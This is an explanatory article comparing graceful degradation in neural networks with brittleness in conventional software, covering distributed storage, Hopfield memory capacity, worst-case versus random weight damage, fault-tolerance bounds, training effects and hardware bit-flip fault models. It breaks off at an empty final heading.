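# Graceful degradation in neural networks compared with brittleness in conventional software

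## What graceful degradation and brittleness mean

Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance as damage to a system increases. Brittleness is the tendency of a small change or fault to cause a large or total failure. Both terms apply to any engineered system. Since the 1980s, textbooks have taught that artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind present-day image recognition and language models, degrade gracefully and that conventional software is brittle. An engineer who puts a network into a car, a satellite or a data centre, where memory faults occasionally alter stored data, may want to rely on graceful degradation. Whether the engineer can do so depends on the type of damage and on what counts as a loss of performance.

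### How a network stores what it knows

A neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a learned number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the products and usually applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation, which exists only while the network processes an input. Units form layers. The first layer takes in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, each later layer works from the activations of the previous layer, and the last layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right. After training, the weights store what the network has learned, and the computer holds each weight as a string of binary digits, or bits.

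A conventional memory stores each item at its own address. *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, calls the equivalent arrangement in a network, with one unit for each item, a local representation. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many items. The network stores connection strengths that can re-create the pattern, rather than a copy of the pattern itself. Because each connection serves many patterns, no single place holds a particular item.

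For example, suppose a system must remember a yes-or-no answer for each of four items. A conventional memory does this with four cells. A network can do it with eight inputs, eight weights and one output unit, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means yes and a negative total means no.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
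| Item A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| Item B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | yes |
| Item C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| Item D | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | |

With these weights the total is +1 for A, B and C and −1 for D. For every item, six of the eight weights push the total towards the right answer and two push it away. Deleting one weight shifts each total by 0.25, so all four answers stay correct after the loss of any three weights. Losing four can bring a total to zero, and losing five can reverse its sign. In the four-cell memory, by contrast, losing any one cell destroys one answer and leaves the other three untouched.

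The same eight weights are brittle under another kind of damage. Overwriting the first weight with −64, instead of deleting it, makes every total strongly negative because that one number outweighs the other seven. A, B and C then all come out as no. Every item uses every weight, so one extreme value affects all of them, whereas an extreme value in a memory cell would spoil only one item.

### Three shapes of decline

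A degradation curve plots performance against the amount of damage. Three shapes cover most of the discussion:

- **Gradual decline.** The line slopes down from full performance, and each further bit of damage costs a little more.
- **Plateau and cliff.** The line runs flat for a while, as if nothing had happened, and then drops steeply.
- **Immediate failure.** The line falls to the bottom at the first fault.

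A system degrades gracefully only if its performance declines gradually as damage increases. Some systems instead perform steadily until damage reaches a threshold, then fail abruptly. These systems tolerate damage, and for some purposes a high threshold is better than a gradual decline, but they are brittle at the threshold. They are also awkward to operate, because operators can't tell from their performance how close they are to failing.

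The shape of the curve depends on the system, the damage and the measure, so the eight-weight network can produce more than one. If we delete the weights that support item A one at a time, the total falls gradually in even steps, but the answer stays right until the fourth deletion. If we instead let the first weight drift downwards and leave the other seven alone, no answer changes until that weight passes −0.75, where A, B and C fail together.

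### From lesioned rats to the claim of 1986

The idea that stored knowledge might fade in proportion to damage is older than working neural networks. The psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, destroyed measured portions of their cerebral cortex, and then counted their mistakes. He published the main results in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he wrote that the degree of memory loss was proportional to the extent of the injury and, within wide limits, independent of its location. He concluded that memory belongs to the total mass of tissue and not to individual cells.

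His data contain more than one kind of curve. The 1929 book reports a plateau for a maze that the rats had learned before surgery. No rat with less than 10 percent of its cortex destroyed lost the habit to any significant degree, and serious loss was rare below 15 percent (passage quoted in Thomas, 1970, *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*).

The results were different when rats had to learn a new maze after surgery. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933), Lashley and Wiley tested whether learning declined continuously with brain damage or only beyond some critical amount. On a maze with eight blind alleys, 60 intact rats made 33 errors on average. Rats with less than 10 percent of the cortex destroyed made 53, and the averages for each further step of 10 percentage points were 143, 293, 449 and 964, the last from only a few animals. Lashley and Wiley found no threshold, and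 the exponential curve they fitted implies that errors doubled with roughly every ten percentage points of cortex lost. Other abilities in rats followed neither pattern, and Lashley and Wiley describe some as having an all-or-nothing relation to one area of the brain.

Averages can hide large differences between individuals. One rat in this experiment had lost 19.9 percent of its cortex and made 468 errors on the eight-alley maze. Another had lost 21.3 percent and made nine errors, fewer than the typical intact animal. Similarly, the average effect of damage across many machines may not tell someone responsible for a single machine how that one will perform.

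The loss depended on the location of the damage as well as the amount, and location mattered more than Lashley had allowed. Thomas reanalysed the retention data for rats with 11.6 to 14.9 percent damage and found that the five with injuries in the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the cortex, had got significantly worse at the maze. The four with little or no injury there had not, though four animals are too few to prove that injuries elsewhere are harmless. In the learning experiment, rats with lesions of about 16 percent centred on the auditory area made 92 errors on average, compared with 154 to 173 for rats with lesions of the same size centred on the motor, visual or touch areas.

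Half a century later the connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, took up Lashley's idea. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton credited him with the essence of distributed representation but judged that he had overstated his case. They illustrate the idea with a network that has four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell. The same sixteen weights store two associations, so that the sight of a rose brings up the smell of a rose and the sight of a steak brings up the smell of a steak. When only the rose association is stored, setting one of the four input values to zero weakens every output but leaves its sign correct. They then assert, without working through an example, that removing units or random connections has similar effects, so that retrieval "degrades gracefully both under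 degraded input and under damage".

In the companion chapter, Hinton and colleagues trained a network to turn the spelling of 20 short words into patterns that stood for their meanings, through a middle layer of 20 units. The intact network was right 99.9 percent of the time. With one middle unit removed, it failed 140 times in 10,000 tests, and the damage typically made several words slightly less reliable without wiping out any one of them. The loss in accuracy was small, but 83 of the 140 failures produced exactly the stored meaning of another word. In those cases, a user would have received a complete and well-formed wrong answer.

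Heavier damage, in the form of noise on every connection to and from the middle layer, cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. The network then relearned quickly, and even words left out of the retraining improved markedly. Hinton and colleagues regard this improvement as characteristic of distributed storage, because retraining on some words repairs weights that the others share. These results come from one tiny network under two kinds of damage, so they establish that the tolerance exists but are too few to show how accuracy changes as damage increases.

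The claim became stronger as it passed into teaching. The textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002) lists graceful degradation among the attractions of the connectionist approach. A classroom exercise, Kutztown University's *PDP Pattern Associator Model to Illustrate Learning and Graceful Degradation*, states the contrast without qualification, saying that "computers suffer catastrophic failure with the slightest degradation of input or hardware", while connectionist models do not. This claim is testable, and there are grounds to doubt both halves of it. A damaged instruction that never runs does not affect a program's output, and a network's tolerance depends on how its designers built and trained it.

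### Damage and bad input

The classroom statement also conflates damage to the network with bad input, which need to be treated separately. Damage changes the network itself, such as when a weight is lost, a stored bit flips from 0 to 1, or a processor computes a wrong activation. With bad input, the network is intact but receives something blurred, incomplete or unlike anything in its training.

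The early writers understandably treated faulty inputs and missing weights together. In the eight-weight network, an input of zero and a missing weight have the same effect on the total, because the product is zero either way. But a faulty input affects only one question, while a missing weight affects every question until someone restores it. In a network with many layers, the equivalence holds only at the first layer.

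A network can tolerate faulty input without tolerating the loss of a unit. McClelland and colleagues use the heading "Graceful degradation" for a passage about faulty cues. It describes a model that stores facts about the members of two gangs and can find the right man from a partly wrong description, as long as the description does not fit someone else better. But the model uses local representation, with one unit reserved for each man, so it is brittle when it loses one of these units. Removing the unit for a gang member called Lance, for example, removes the only path from his name to his age, gang and occupation.

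### What a judge of a real system has to ask

The order of these questions matters, because each answer narrows the next.

1. Which faults can occur, where, how often, and how long do they last? The statement that answers this is a fault model. Deleted weights and overwritten weights gave opposite results in the example above.
2. Which losses count? A small drop in average accuracy may be acceptable where one confident wrong answer is not.
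3. What does the degradation curve look like under those faults and by that measure? Finding out requires fault injection, which means introducing faults deliberately and measuring the effect, and the worst runs matter as well as the average.
4. Does the network have a single point of failure, one component whose loss or corruption makes the whole system fail? Random tests can easily miss it.
5. What have the designers done to make the network more tolerant or to protect its weak places, and at what cost?
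6. Would anybody notice the damage? Hardware can produce a wrong result and raise no error signal, a fault known as silent data corruption, and a network that goes on giving plausible answers helps to hide it.
7. How would conventional software doing the same job fare under the same faults?
8. How much weight can the measured tolerance bear in an argument that the whole system is reliable enough for its use?

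## Why spreading information over many weights slows the loss

The eight-weight network kept all its answers after three deletions because each weight supplied only a small part of any total. Applying the same arithmetic to a larger memory shows how fast errors grow with damage and what must be given up to gain this tolerance.

### Signal and crosstalk in an associative memory

An associative memory recalls a whole stored pattern from a part of it. The hologram was a popular model for this in the 1960s, but Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) argued in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* that other devices could improve on it. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) described an associative memory that is easy to analyse, and wrote that its collective behaviour is only weakly sensitive to the failure of individual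 devices.

The memory has N units, each holding +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. (Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, but he noted that ±1 doubles the storage at a given accuracy.) The weight between two units is a sum with one term for each of the P stored patterns. The term is +1 if the pattern gives the two units the same value and −1 if it gives them opposite ones. To recall a pattern, each unit adds up its weighted inputs from the others and takes the sign of the total.

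Suppose the stored patterns are random, the units are set to one of them, and a fraction f of the connections is then deleted at random. When one unit recomputes its value, about (1−f)N connections still reach it. Each carries one term from the pattern being recalled, which always pushes the total by 1 in the right direction, so together these terms give a signal of about (1−f)N.

Each surviving connection also carries P−1 terms from the other patterns, and these push by 1 in either direction, like coin tosses. Their sum is the crosstalk. The sum of m coin tosses typically lands about √m from zero, because most of the tosses cancel. With P−1 rounded to P, the crosstalk is therefore about √((1−f)NP), and

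signal / crosstalk = √((1−f)N/P)

A unit takes the wrong value if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than it. The crosstalk behaves like a sum of many coin tosses, which follows a bell curve, so the ratio of the signal to the typical crosstalk determines the chance of an error. The results below compare a network of 1,000 units storing 50 patterns with a local store of 50 items.

| Connections or locations deleted | Signal / crosstalk | Chance that a unit is wrong | Wrong units per 1,000 | Items lost from the local store |
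|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 | 0.0004% | 0.004 | 0 of 50 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.08% | 0.8 | 25 of 50 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3% | 23 | 40 of 50 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 8% | 79 | 45 of 50 |

The loss is slow because deleting connections removes some of the crosstalk along with the signal. Deleting half the connections halves the signal, but the ratio of signal to crosstalk drops by only 29 percent.

Whether the network has done better than the local store depends on the measure. At 50 percent deletion, a recalled pattern contains less than one wrong unit on average, but about 54 percent of patterns contain at least one. One wrong pixel in 1,000 hardly matters in a picture, but one wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless. If every unit must be correct, the network has lost about as many items as the local store.

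### The margin is spare capacity

The comparison also favors the network because it uses far more hardware. The network has nearly a million connections for fifty patterns of 1,000 bits, or about 20 connections per bit. A local store with a million cells could keep 20 copies of each bit. If half of those cells were lost at random, the chance of losing all 20 copies of a given bit would be about one in a million. The network gets about 800 units in a million wrong under the same damage. Plain copying therefore protects against simple deletion better than distributed storage does. However, the network can recall a pattern from an incomplete cue, and its storage method provides redundancy automatically.

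Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, calculated how much storage an associative net gives up to tolerate failures. The net has a million input lines crossing a million output lines, with an on-off switch at each crossing. It stores pairs of messages, and each message activates a small number of lines. With perfect switches, the best design holds about 2 billion pairs and uses 17 active lines per message. A design that still works after 5 percent of the "on" switches have failed holds 560 million pairs. One that survives the failure of half of them holds 39 million and needs 84 active lines per message, so that each output has a larger total to average over. Because longer messages carry more information, the amount of information stored in this last design falls less sharply than the number of pairs, by about twelvefold. Willshaw considered only switches that fail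 by turning off. The designer also has to decide in advance to store fewer pairs.

### Why a full memory collapses

A network without spare capacity recalls its patterns less reliably. Hopfield simulated a network of 100 units. With five stored patterns, nearly all were stable. With 15, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the other half ended in states quite unlike the originals. He put the practical limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit and warned that exceeding capacity makes every pattern irretrievable. Physicists later calculated a limit of about 0.138 patterns per unit for very large networks.

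The one-step formula does not predict this collapse. At 0.138 patterns per unit, the signal is 2.7 times the crosstalk, and only about 0.4 percent of units come out wrong. But these errors affect the next step, because the units take their input from each other. A wrong unit subtracts from the signal instead of adding to it, so if a fraction e of the units is wrong, the signal shrinks to (1−2e) of its former size. The wrong units also tend to match some other stored pattern, which strengthens the crosstalk from that pattern. Below the limit, the network settles with a few units wrong, but above it, each step produces more errors than the last, and the network ends up far from the pattern it started with. All the patterns share the same weights, so they all become irretrievable at about the same load.

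Damage affects a memory much as overloading does, because the same patterns must share fewer connections. If we feed the errors in the table back into the network and treat the crosstalk as independent noise at each step, the error rises only from 2.3 to about 3 percent at 80 percent deletion, but from 8 to about 19 percent at 90 percent deletion. These figures are optimistic for a densely connected network, where the crosstalk at different steps is not independent.

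The 0.138 limit doesn't carry over exactly to a damaged network either. Random deletion can remove the connection from one unit to another and leave the return connection in place. *Reducing a cortical network to a Potts model yields storage capacity estimates* (2017) explains that the standard method for calculating capacity does not apply without symmetric connections. In practice, a memory loaded to 0.13 patterns per unit recalls well when intact but can tolerate almost no damage.

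### Why some bits must be heavy

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra found the same trade-off in conventional computing. He had written that computing has no meaningful measure under which small changes have small effects. When a reader challenged this claim, Dijkstra (1992) replied with a counting argument in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*.

If n bits store a number and flipping any one bit changes the number by at most one, the number's range is at most n, because at most n flips turn any setting of the bits into any other. Ordinary binary code has a range of 2ⁿ−1, which is 255 for 8 bits and about 4.3 billion for 32 bits. A designer who wants a range of 255 without any bit that changes the number by more than one needs 255 bits, and can store the number as the count of bits that are on. Dijkstra's "never" assumes that people won't use an exponential number of bits where a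 linear number is enough.

The argument proves that a compact code must contain some heavy bits, but not that most of its bits are heavy. Flipping the lowest bit of a binary number, for example, changes the number by only one step. A program may also never use the damaged value.

The same argument applies inside a neural network, because the computer stores each weight in a compact binary code. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping one particular bit turns 0.25 into about 8.5 × 10³⁷, which is far larger in magnitude than the −64 that made the eight-weight network fail.

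### Random and worst-case damage in a trained network

Nobody writes the weights of a modern network by formula as Hopfield did. Training finds them by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on its training examples. The effect of small damage on the loss follows from a standard expansion around the trained weights:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ

Here L is the loss, w is the list of the n trained weights, and δ is the list of changes that the damage makes to them. H, the Hessian, is an n-by-n table. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j, which is how the slope along one weight changes as the other moves. The expression δᵀHδ multiplies each entry of H by the changes to its two weights and adds up the results. The expansion has no first-order term because the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum.

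Let ε be the size of the damage, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The increase in loss depends on ε and on the direction of the damage, meaning which weights change and in what proportion. H has n perpendicular directions along which the loss curves independently. The curvature along each is an eigenvalue λ of H, and the largest is λmax. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, tr(H), which is also the sum of H's diagonal entries.

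Random damage spreads ε² evenly over all n directions on average, so each gets a share of ε²/n. The expected rise in loss is therefore

½ε² · tr(H)/n

Damage of the same size that lies entirely along the steepest direction costs

½ε² · λmax

The first expression contains the average curvature and the second the maximum. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along 100 directions and is flat along the rest. The trace is then 1,000 and the average curvature 0.001. Damage of size 1 raises the loss by 0.0005 if its direction is random and by 5, or 10,000 times as much, if it follows one of the steep directions. In general the ratio is nλmax/tr(H), which approaches n when a single direction has nearly all the curvature. More weights can therefore make a network safer against random damage without making it safer against the worst case.

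Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, measured this gap using a closely related matrix that tracks changes in the network's output rather than in the loss. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on small photographs in ten classes. It was right 91 percent of the time when intact, and random changes of size 1 left its accuracy between 88 and 91 percent. A change of the same size along the steep directions cut its accuracy to 13 percent, little better than guessing, and the network labelled most of the pictures as cars. Fewer than one direction in 10,000 was steep by their criterion. A smaller network for handwritten digits scored 98 percent intact, at least 97.2 percent after each of 1,000 random changes, and 70 percent after a designed one.

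A steep direction usually combines changes to many weights, so a single memory fault seldom moves a network in such a direction, although some networks have individual weights that nearly all their performance depends on. The expansion holds only for small changes near a minimum of a smooth loss, so it covers slight noise on every weight but not deleting half a layer or changing a weight to 10³⁷.

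### What the theoretical bounds guarantee

One approach to larger damage is to prove a limit on the harm it does. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) treated each unit as a device that can fail on its own, as in neuromorphic hardware, where the units are physical circuits. They allowed no retraining after the failure and made no assumption about how the network had learned.

They ask why designers include units that a network can lose without harm. Their answer is that designers over-provision because nobody knows the smallest network that would do a given job. A network with the minimum number of units for the required accuracy tolerates no failures.

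The result for one layer is easy to derive. Suppose the output may differ from the correct value by at most 0.10, and the intact network is never off by more than 0.04. The slack is 0.06. Each unit sends a value between 0 and 1, and the output multiplies it by a weight. A unit that falls silent therefore shifts the output by no more than the largest weight, w_max, and the network is certain to tolerate

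number of failed units ≤ slack / w_max

With a largest weight of 0.01, the bound is six units. It is tight because the six most important units might fail just when an input drives them all to their maximum.

With several layers, an error can grow on its way to the output. In the worst case, each later layer multiplies it by three factors: the number of working units in the layer, the largest weight leading into it, and the steepest slope of the activation function (the function each unit applies to its total input). A layer with 100 units, a largest weight of 0.2 and a steepest slope of ¼ can multiply an error by 5, and four such layers can multiply it by 625, so the guarantee soon becomes too weak to use for deep networks. Errors from real damage rarely all add up in the same direction through the largest weight of each layer, as this calculation assumes.

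El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also considered units that send arbitrary values instead of sending nothing. Unless the hardware or the design caps those values, no network tolerates even one such unit, because a large enough value outweighs the contributions of all the others.

Testing every case can't make up for the weakness of worst-case bounds, because there are too many cases. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) imagined a satellite chip with 150 units that might lose 50 of them over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50 units, and each would need testing on every possible input. They proposed an estimate for the average case, which uses average weights in place of the largest ones, and checked it on small random networks and on networks that read handwritten digits. As in the worst case, networks with small, evenly distributed weights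 tolerated failures best.

In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) studied the probability of serious harm to a network's output. In their model, each unit independently stops producing output with a small probability p. If sᵢ is the shift in the network's output when unit i stops, then to a first approximation the average error is p times the sum of the sᵢ, and the variance, which measures the error's spread around that average, is p times the sum of their squares.

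Two extreme networks show why the squares matter. In the first, the output is the average of 1,000 units that each hold the value 1, so every sᵢ is −0.001. In the second, the output copies a single unit with the value 1 and does not use the other 999. Let p be one in a thousand. The average error is −0.001 in both networks, but the variance is one millionth in the first and one thousandth in the second. Among a thousand copies of the first network, most have outputs off by at most a few thousandths. Among a thousand copies of the second, about 999 have the correct output and about one loses its output entirely.

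Applying a standard inequality to the variance shows that the first network's error has at most a 1 percent chance of differing from its average by more than 0.01. For networks that spread their work evenly, the variance falls in proportion to the width of the layers, but adding units doesn't change the average error. A single narrow layer can undo the benefit, because it becomes a single point of failure.

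The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Units fail independently, and rarely, with a probability of about one in a thousand or less.
- Each layer has at least about 100 units.
- Neighbouring units do similar work, so that a wider layer is a finer-grained version of a narrower one.
- The activation function is smooth. This excludes the widely used ReLU function, which has a corner at zero.
- A failed unit sends zero.

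The last assumption rules out the corrupted values that do the most harm in the earlier analysis. The independence assumption is also doubtful if one faulty chip computes many units. In experiments on small digit-reading networks, the predicted variance fell as layers got wider. When used to rank networks by how much random unit loss they were trained with, it put only 3.6 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 31.7 percent for a variance estimate based on worst-case reasoning. The formula looks useful for comparing designs, even where it can't certify a particular design.

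### How far spare capacity explains the tolerance

If a neural network tolerates damage because it has spare capacity, it should be possible to remove part of the trained network with little loss of performance, and the tolerance should shrink as the spare capacity is used up.

Engineers prune and quantize networks to save memory and time. Pruning deletes weights or units that contribute little, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. If the network still works well, it had more weights or precision than it needed. But success at pruning overstates how well a network tolerates faults, because engineers pick the least useful weights and often retrain the rest, while a fault can hit any weight and no retraining follows. Average performance can also hold steady while the network gets much worse on particular kinds of input.

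Random deletion is the fairer test, and Raghavan and colleagues ran it on whole units. A digit-reading network with one hidden layer of 400 units lost only about 10 percent of its performance when they removed 80 percent of those units, but performance broke down sharply beyond about 90 percent. VGG-11 lost nothing noticeable until about 60 percent of the units in a layer were gone, and then it too broke down. This pattern fits the idea of a margin that hides damage until it runs out. It also means that neither network degraded gracefully over the whole range, and that testing VGG-11 only up to 50 percent damage would have missed the breakdown.

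The associative memory behaves similarly under low precision. Hopfield tried keeping only the sign of each weight, and found that this multiplies the ratio of signal to crosstalk by √(2/π), or about 0.8. Deleting 36 percent of the connections would reduce the ratio by the same amount. In the network with 1,000 units and 50 patterns, a weight can take 51 different values, and cutting these to two raises the error per unit from 0.0004 to 0.018 percent. With half the connections deleted, the one-bit network gets 0.6 percent of its units wrong, compared with 0.08 percent for the full-precision network. Because quantization and damage reduce the same margin, a reliability figure measured before quantization does not apply afterward.

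Longer training also tests the capacity account, because a language model with a fixed number of weights learns more as it reads more text and so should have less slack. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They then added random noise to the weights, at the same strength for every model, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise raised its perplexity. Beyond a certain amount of training, the longer-trained models had higher perplexity than the others after the noise was added, although theirs had been lower before. This point came earlier when the noise was stronger.

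The associative memory predicts this, since storing 100 patterns in it instead of 50 raises the error from 0.08 to 1.3 percent when half its weights are deleted. A comparison of larger models by Springer and colleagues is consistent with this. They fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained them further for a particular use. A model with 1 billion weights performed worse afterward if its original training had run past about 2.5 trillion tokens, while a model with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion. However, fine-tuning is a deliberate change, not a fault, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about damage.

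The way training ends also matters, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Along a direction with curvature λ, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1−ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle there. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, which lets the weights move into such regions, where λmax is larger and the worst-case damage raises the loss more.

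Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of several language models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, so their measure of sharpness is also a test of damage. Two of the models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that time, even as they were trained on more text, and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. If the amount of text alone made the models more sensitive, their sensitivity should have risen throughout training.

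Their fine-tuning results are also hard to explain by capacity alone. Among models that reached the same training loss, those trained with a low learning rate kept more of their earlier abilities. If the new material had simply used up capacity, the learning rate would not have affected how much they kept.

The two accounts are not fully reconciled. Every model in the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues finished with a learning rate of zero, so a difference in the final rate can't explain why the longer-trained models were more fragile. Longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which may be part of the reason. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the learning rate's effect is correlational. They also note that language models use more complicated training methods than the one for which the 2/η limit is well established.

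Work on quantization supports the view that training matters as well as size. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, changed only the learning rate and found that higher rates led to smaller quantization errors. They also tried averaging the weights from several points in training instead of lowering the rate. The averaged model was worse than the models with a lowered rate at full precision, but better than all of them at 3 bits per weight.

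Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore differ in their tolerance to faults, and the one that scores higher when intact may degrade more when damaged. A tolerance measurement applies only to the set of weights tested, so it needs to be repeated after any further training, pruning or quantization.

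## Deciding which damage and which losses count

Before testing how well a network tolerates damage, an engineer has to decide what damage to apply and what to count as a loss. Either decision can reverse the conclusion about the same network, so a test result means little unless the engineer reports both.

### Kinds of fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A fault is a cause, such as a broken transistor. An error is the wrong value it produces inside the system, and a failure is wrong service delivered to the user. Many errors never become failures, because the system overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. The paper sorts faults by eight properties and identifies 31 likely combinations. For a neural network, the most important questions are whether a fault affects memory or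 computation, how long it lasts, whether faults occur singly or together, and whether somebody causes them on purpose.

A memory fault changes a stored number, usually a weight. A computation fault leaves stored numbers intact but makes the processor multiply or add wrongly, so error-correcting memory can't fix it. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, simulated computation faults in a chip modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit. The chip has a 256-by-256 grid of units, each of which multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to a running total and passes the total on. With four of the 65,536 units faulty, the accuracy of a speech-recognition network fell from 74.13 to 39.69 percent. The faults fixed points in the circuit at 0 or 1 and often affected the high-order bits of the total, which made the errors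 very large.

Zhang and colleagues then had the chip skip its faulty units, which has the same effect as setting their weights to zero. The speech network now lost almost no accuracy with a quarter of all units, some 16,000, faulty. Without skipping, it had lost nearly half its accuracy when only four units contributed wrong numbers.

Those faults were permanent, so they affected every calculation that used the faulty units. A transient fault lasts only a moment. In a small digit-reading network, *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) found that permanent faults caused more errors than transient ones. But a transient fault can have a lasting effect if it changes memory. If a particle strike flips a bit in a stored weight, the weight stays wrong until the system reloads it. A flipped activation usually disappears with the input that produced it, though in a chatbot its effects can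 persist because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

Deliberate faults need a separate fault model. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a person who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that let them bypass the software's security. An attacker who can choose which bits to change will look for the steep directions described in the previous section, so an average over random flips doesn't measure the damage they could do.

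### How many faults to expect

For accidental memory faults, the expected number of flips is the number of bits multiplied by the chance that each one flips during the period of interest, such as the time between two reloads of the weights. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits. If each bit has a 1 in 10¹² chance of flipping during the period, the expected number of flips is 0.128.

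If the flips are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.128), or 12 percent. In a fleet of 1,000 such machines, about 880 would have no flipped bit, about 113 would have one, and seven or eight would have more. Under this fault model, the useful test is a single flip, repeated at many positions. A degradation curve that runs out to millions of flips measures damage that would practically never occur.

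*A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators* (2020) distinguishes single-event upsets from multi-bit upsets, in which one event corrupts several bits. If bit flips came in groups of ten at the same overall rate, the chance of any damage would drop from 12 to 1.3 percent, but each damaged machine would have ten wrong bits, possibly in neighbouring weights.

The rate of one in 10¹² is an assumption for this example, and field data don't easily replace it. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports the errors of NVIDIA H100 processors in one computing system since August 2024. They include ten double-bit memory errors and nine other uncorrectable memory errors that the hardware kept from spreading, and the mean time between errors of all kinds was 4,114 hours. To convert these counts into a rate per bit, we would need the amount of memory and the hours in service, and the rate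 would still leave out silent errors because the hardware logs only the errors it detects. A range is therefore a better estimate. For the same model, the expected number of flips is 1.3 at a rate of one in 10¹¹ bits and 0.013 at one in 10¹³.

### One weight, bit by bit

What a single flip does depends on which bit it hits. The 16-bit format float16 stores a number as one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Reading the exponent and the fraction as whole numbers, the value of an ordinary number is

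± (1 + fraction/1024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

The weight 0.5 has the sign bit 0, the exponent 01110, which is 14, and a fraction of zero. Flipping one bit at a time gives these results:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Exponent, top bit | 32,768 |
| Exponent, second bit | 0.002 |
| Exponent, third bit | 0.031 |
| Exponent, fourth bit | 0.125 |
| Exponent, last bit | 1 |
| Fraction, top bit | 0.75 |
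| Fraction, last bit | 0.5005 |

Fifteen of the sixteen possible bit flips leave a float16 weight of 0.5 between −0.5 and 1, where the other weights can often make up for the change. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 65,536, as it does every ordinary float16 weight smaller than 1. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinite. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

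One bit in sixteen is a top exponent bit, so the expected number of these flips in the model with 8 billion weights is 0.128/16, or 0.008, per period. That is rare for one machine, but a fleet of 1,000 would average eight per period. A test with a few dozen random flips might easily include only one or two of this kind, and a tester might then discard those runs as outliers.

This lopsidedness may also explain why *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* found that bits stuck at 1 did more harm than bits stuck at 0. Most of the high-order bits in small positive numbers are already 0, so being stuck at 0 doesn't change them.

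An 8-bit integer format limits the harm from a flipped bit. Suppose the computer stores a weight of 0.5 as the integer 64, with a scale of 1/128. In the usual binary code for signed integers, 64 is 01000000. Flipping the top bit gives −64, which stands for −0.5, and every other flip gives a number between 0 and 96. No single flip can move an 8-bit integer by more than 128 steps, about half the range. But many weights normally share one scale, and the scale is often a floating-point number. A flip in its top exponent bit would enlarge all of those weights.

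The harm also depends on the activation that the weight multiplies. If the activation is zero, even a weight of 32,768 has no effect. A modest change to the weight can matter if the activation comes from an outlier channel, a position in a layer's activations whose values are persistently far larger than the others. Researchers measure such effects directly by injecting faults into language models, but the arithmetic already shows a gap in the argument from distributed representation. Training may spread knowledge over billions of weights, but each weight is still a compact, fragile code of the kind that Dijkstra's counting argument describes. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes its contribution 65,535 times as much as deleting the weight does.

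### What average accuracy leaves out

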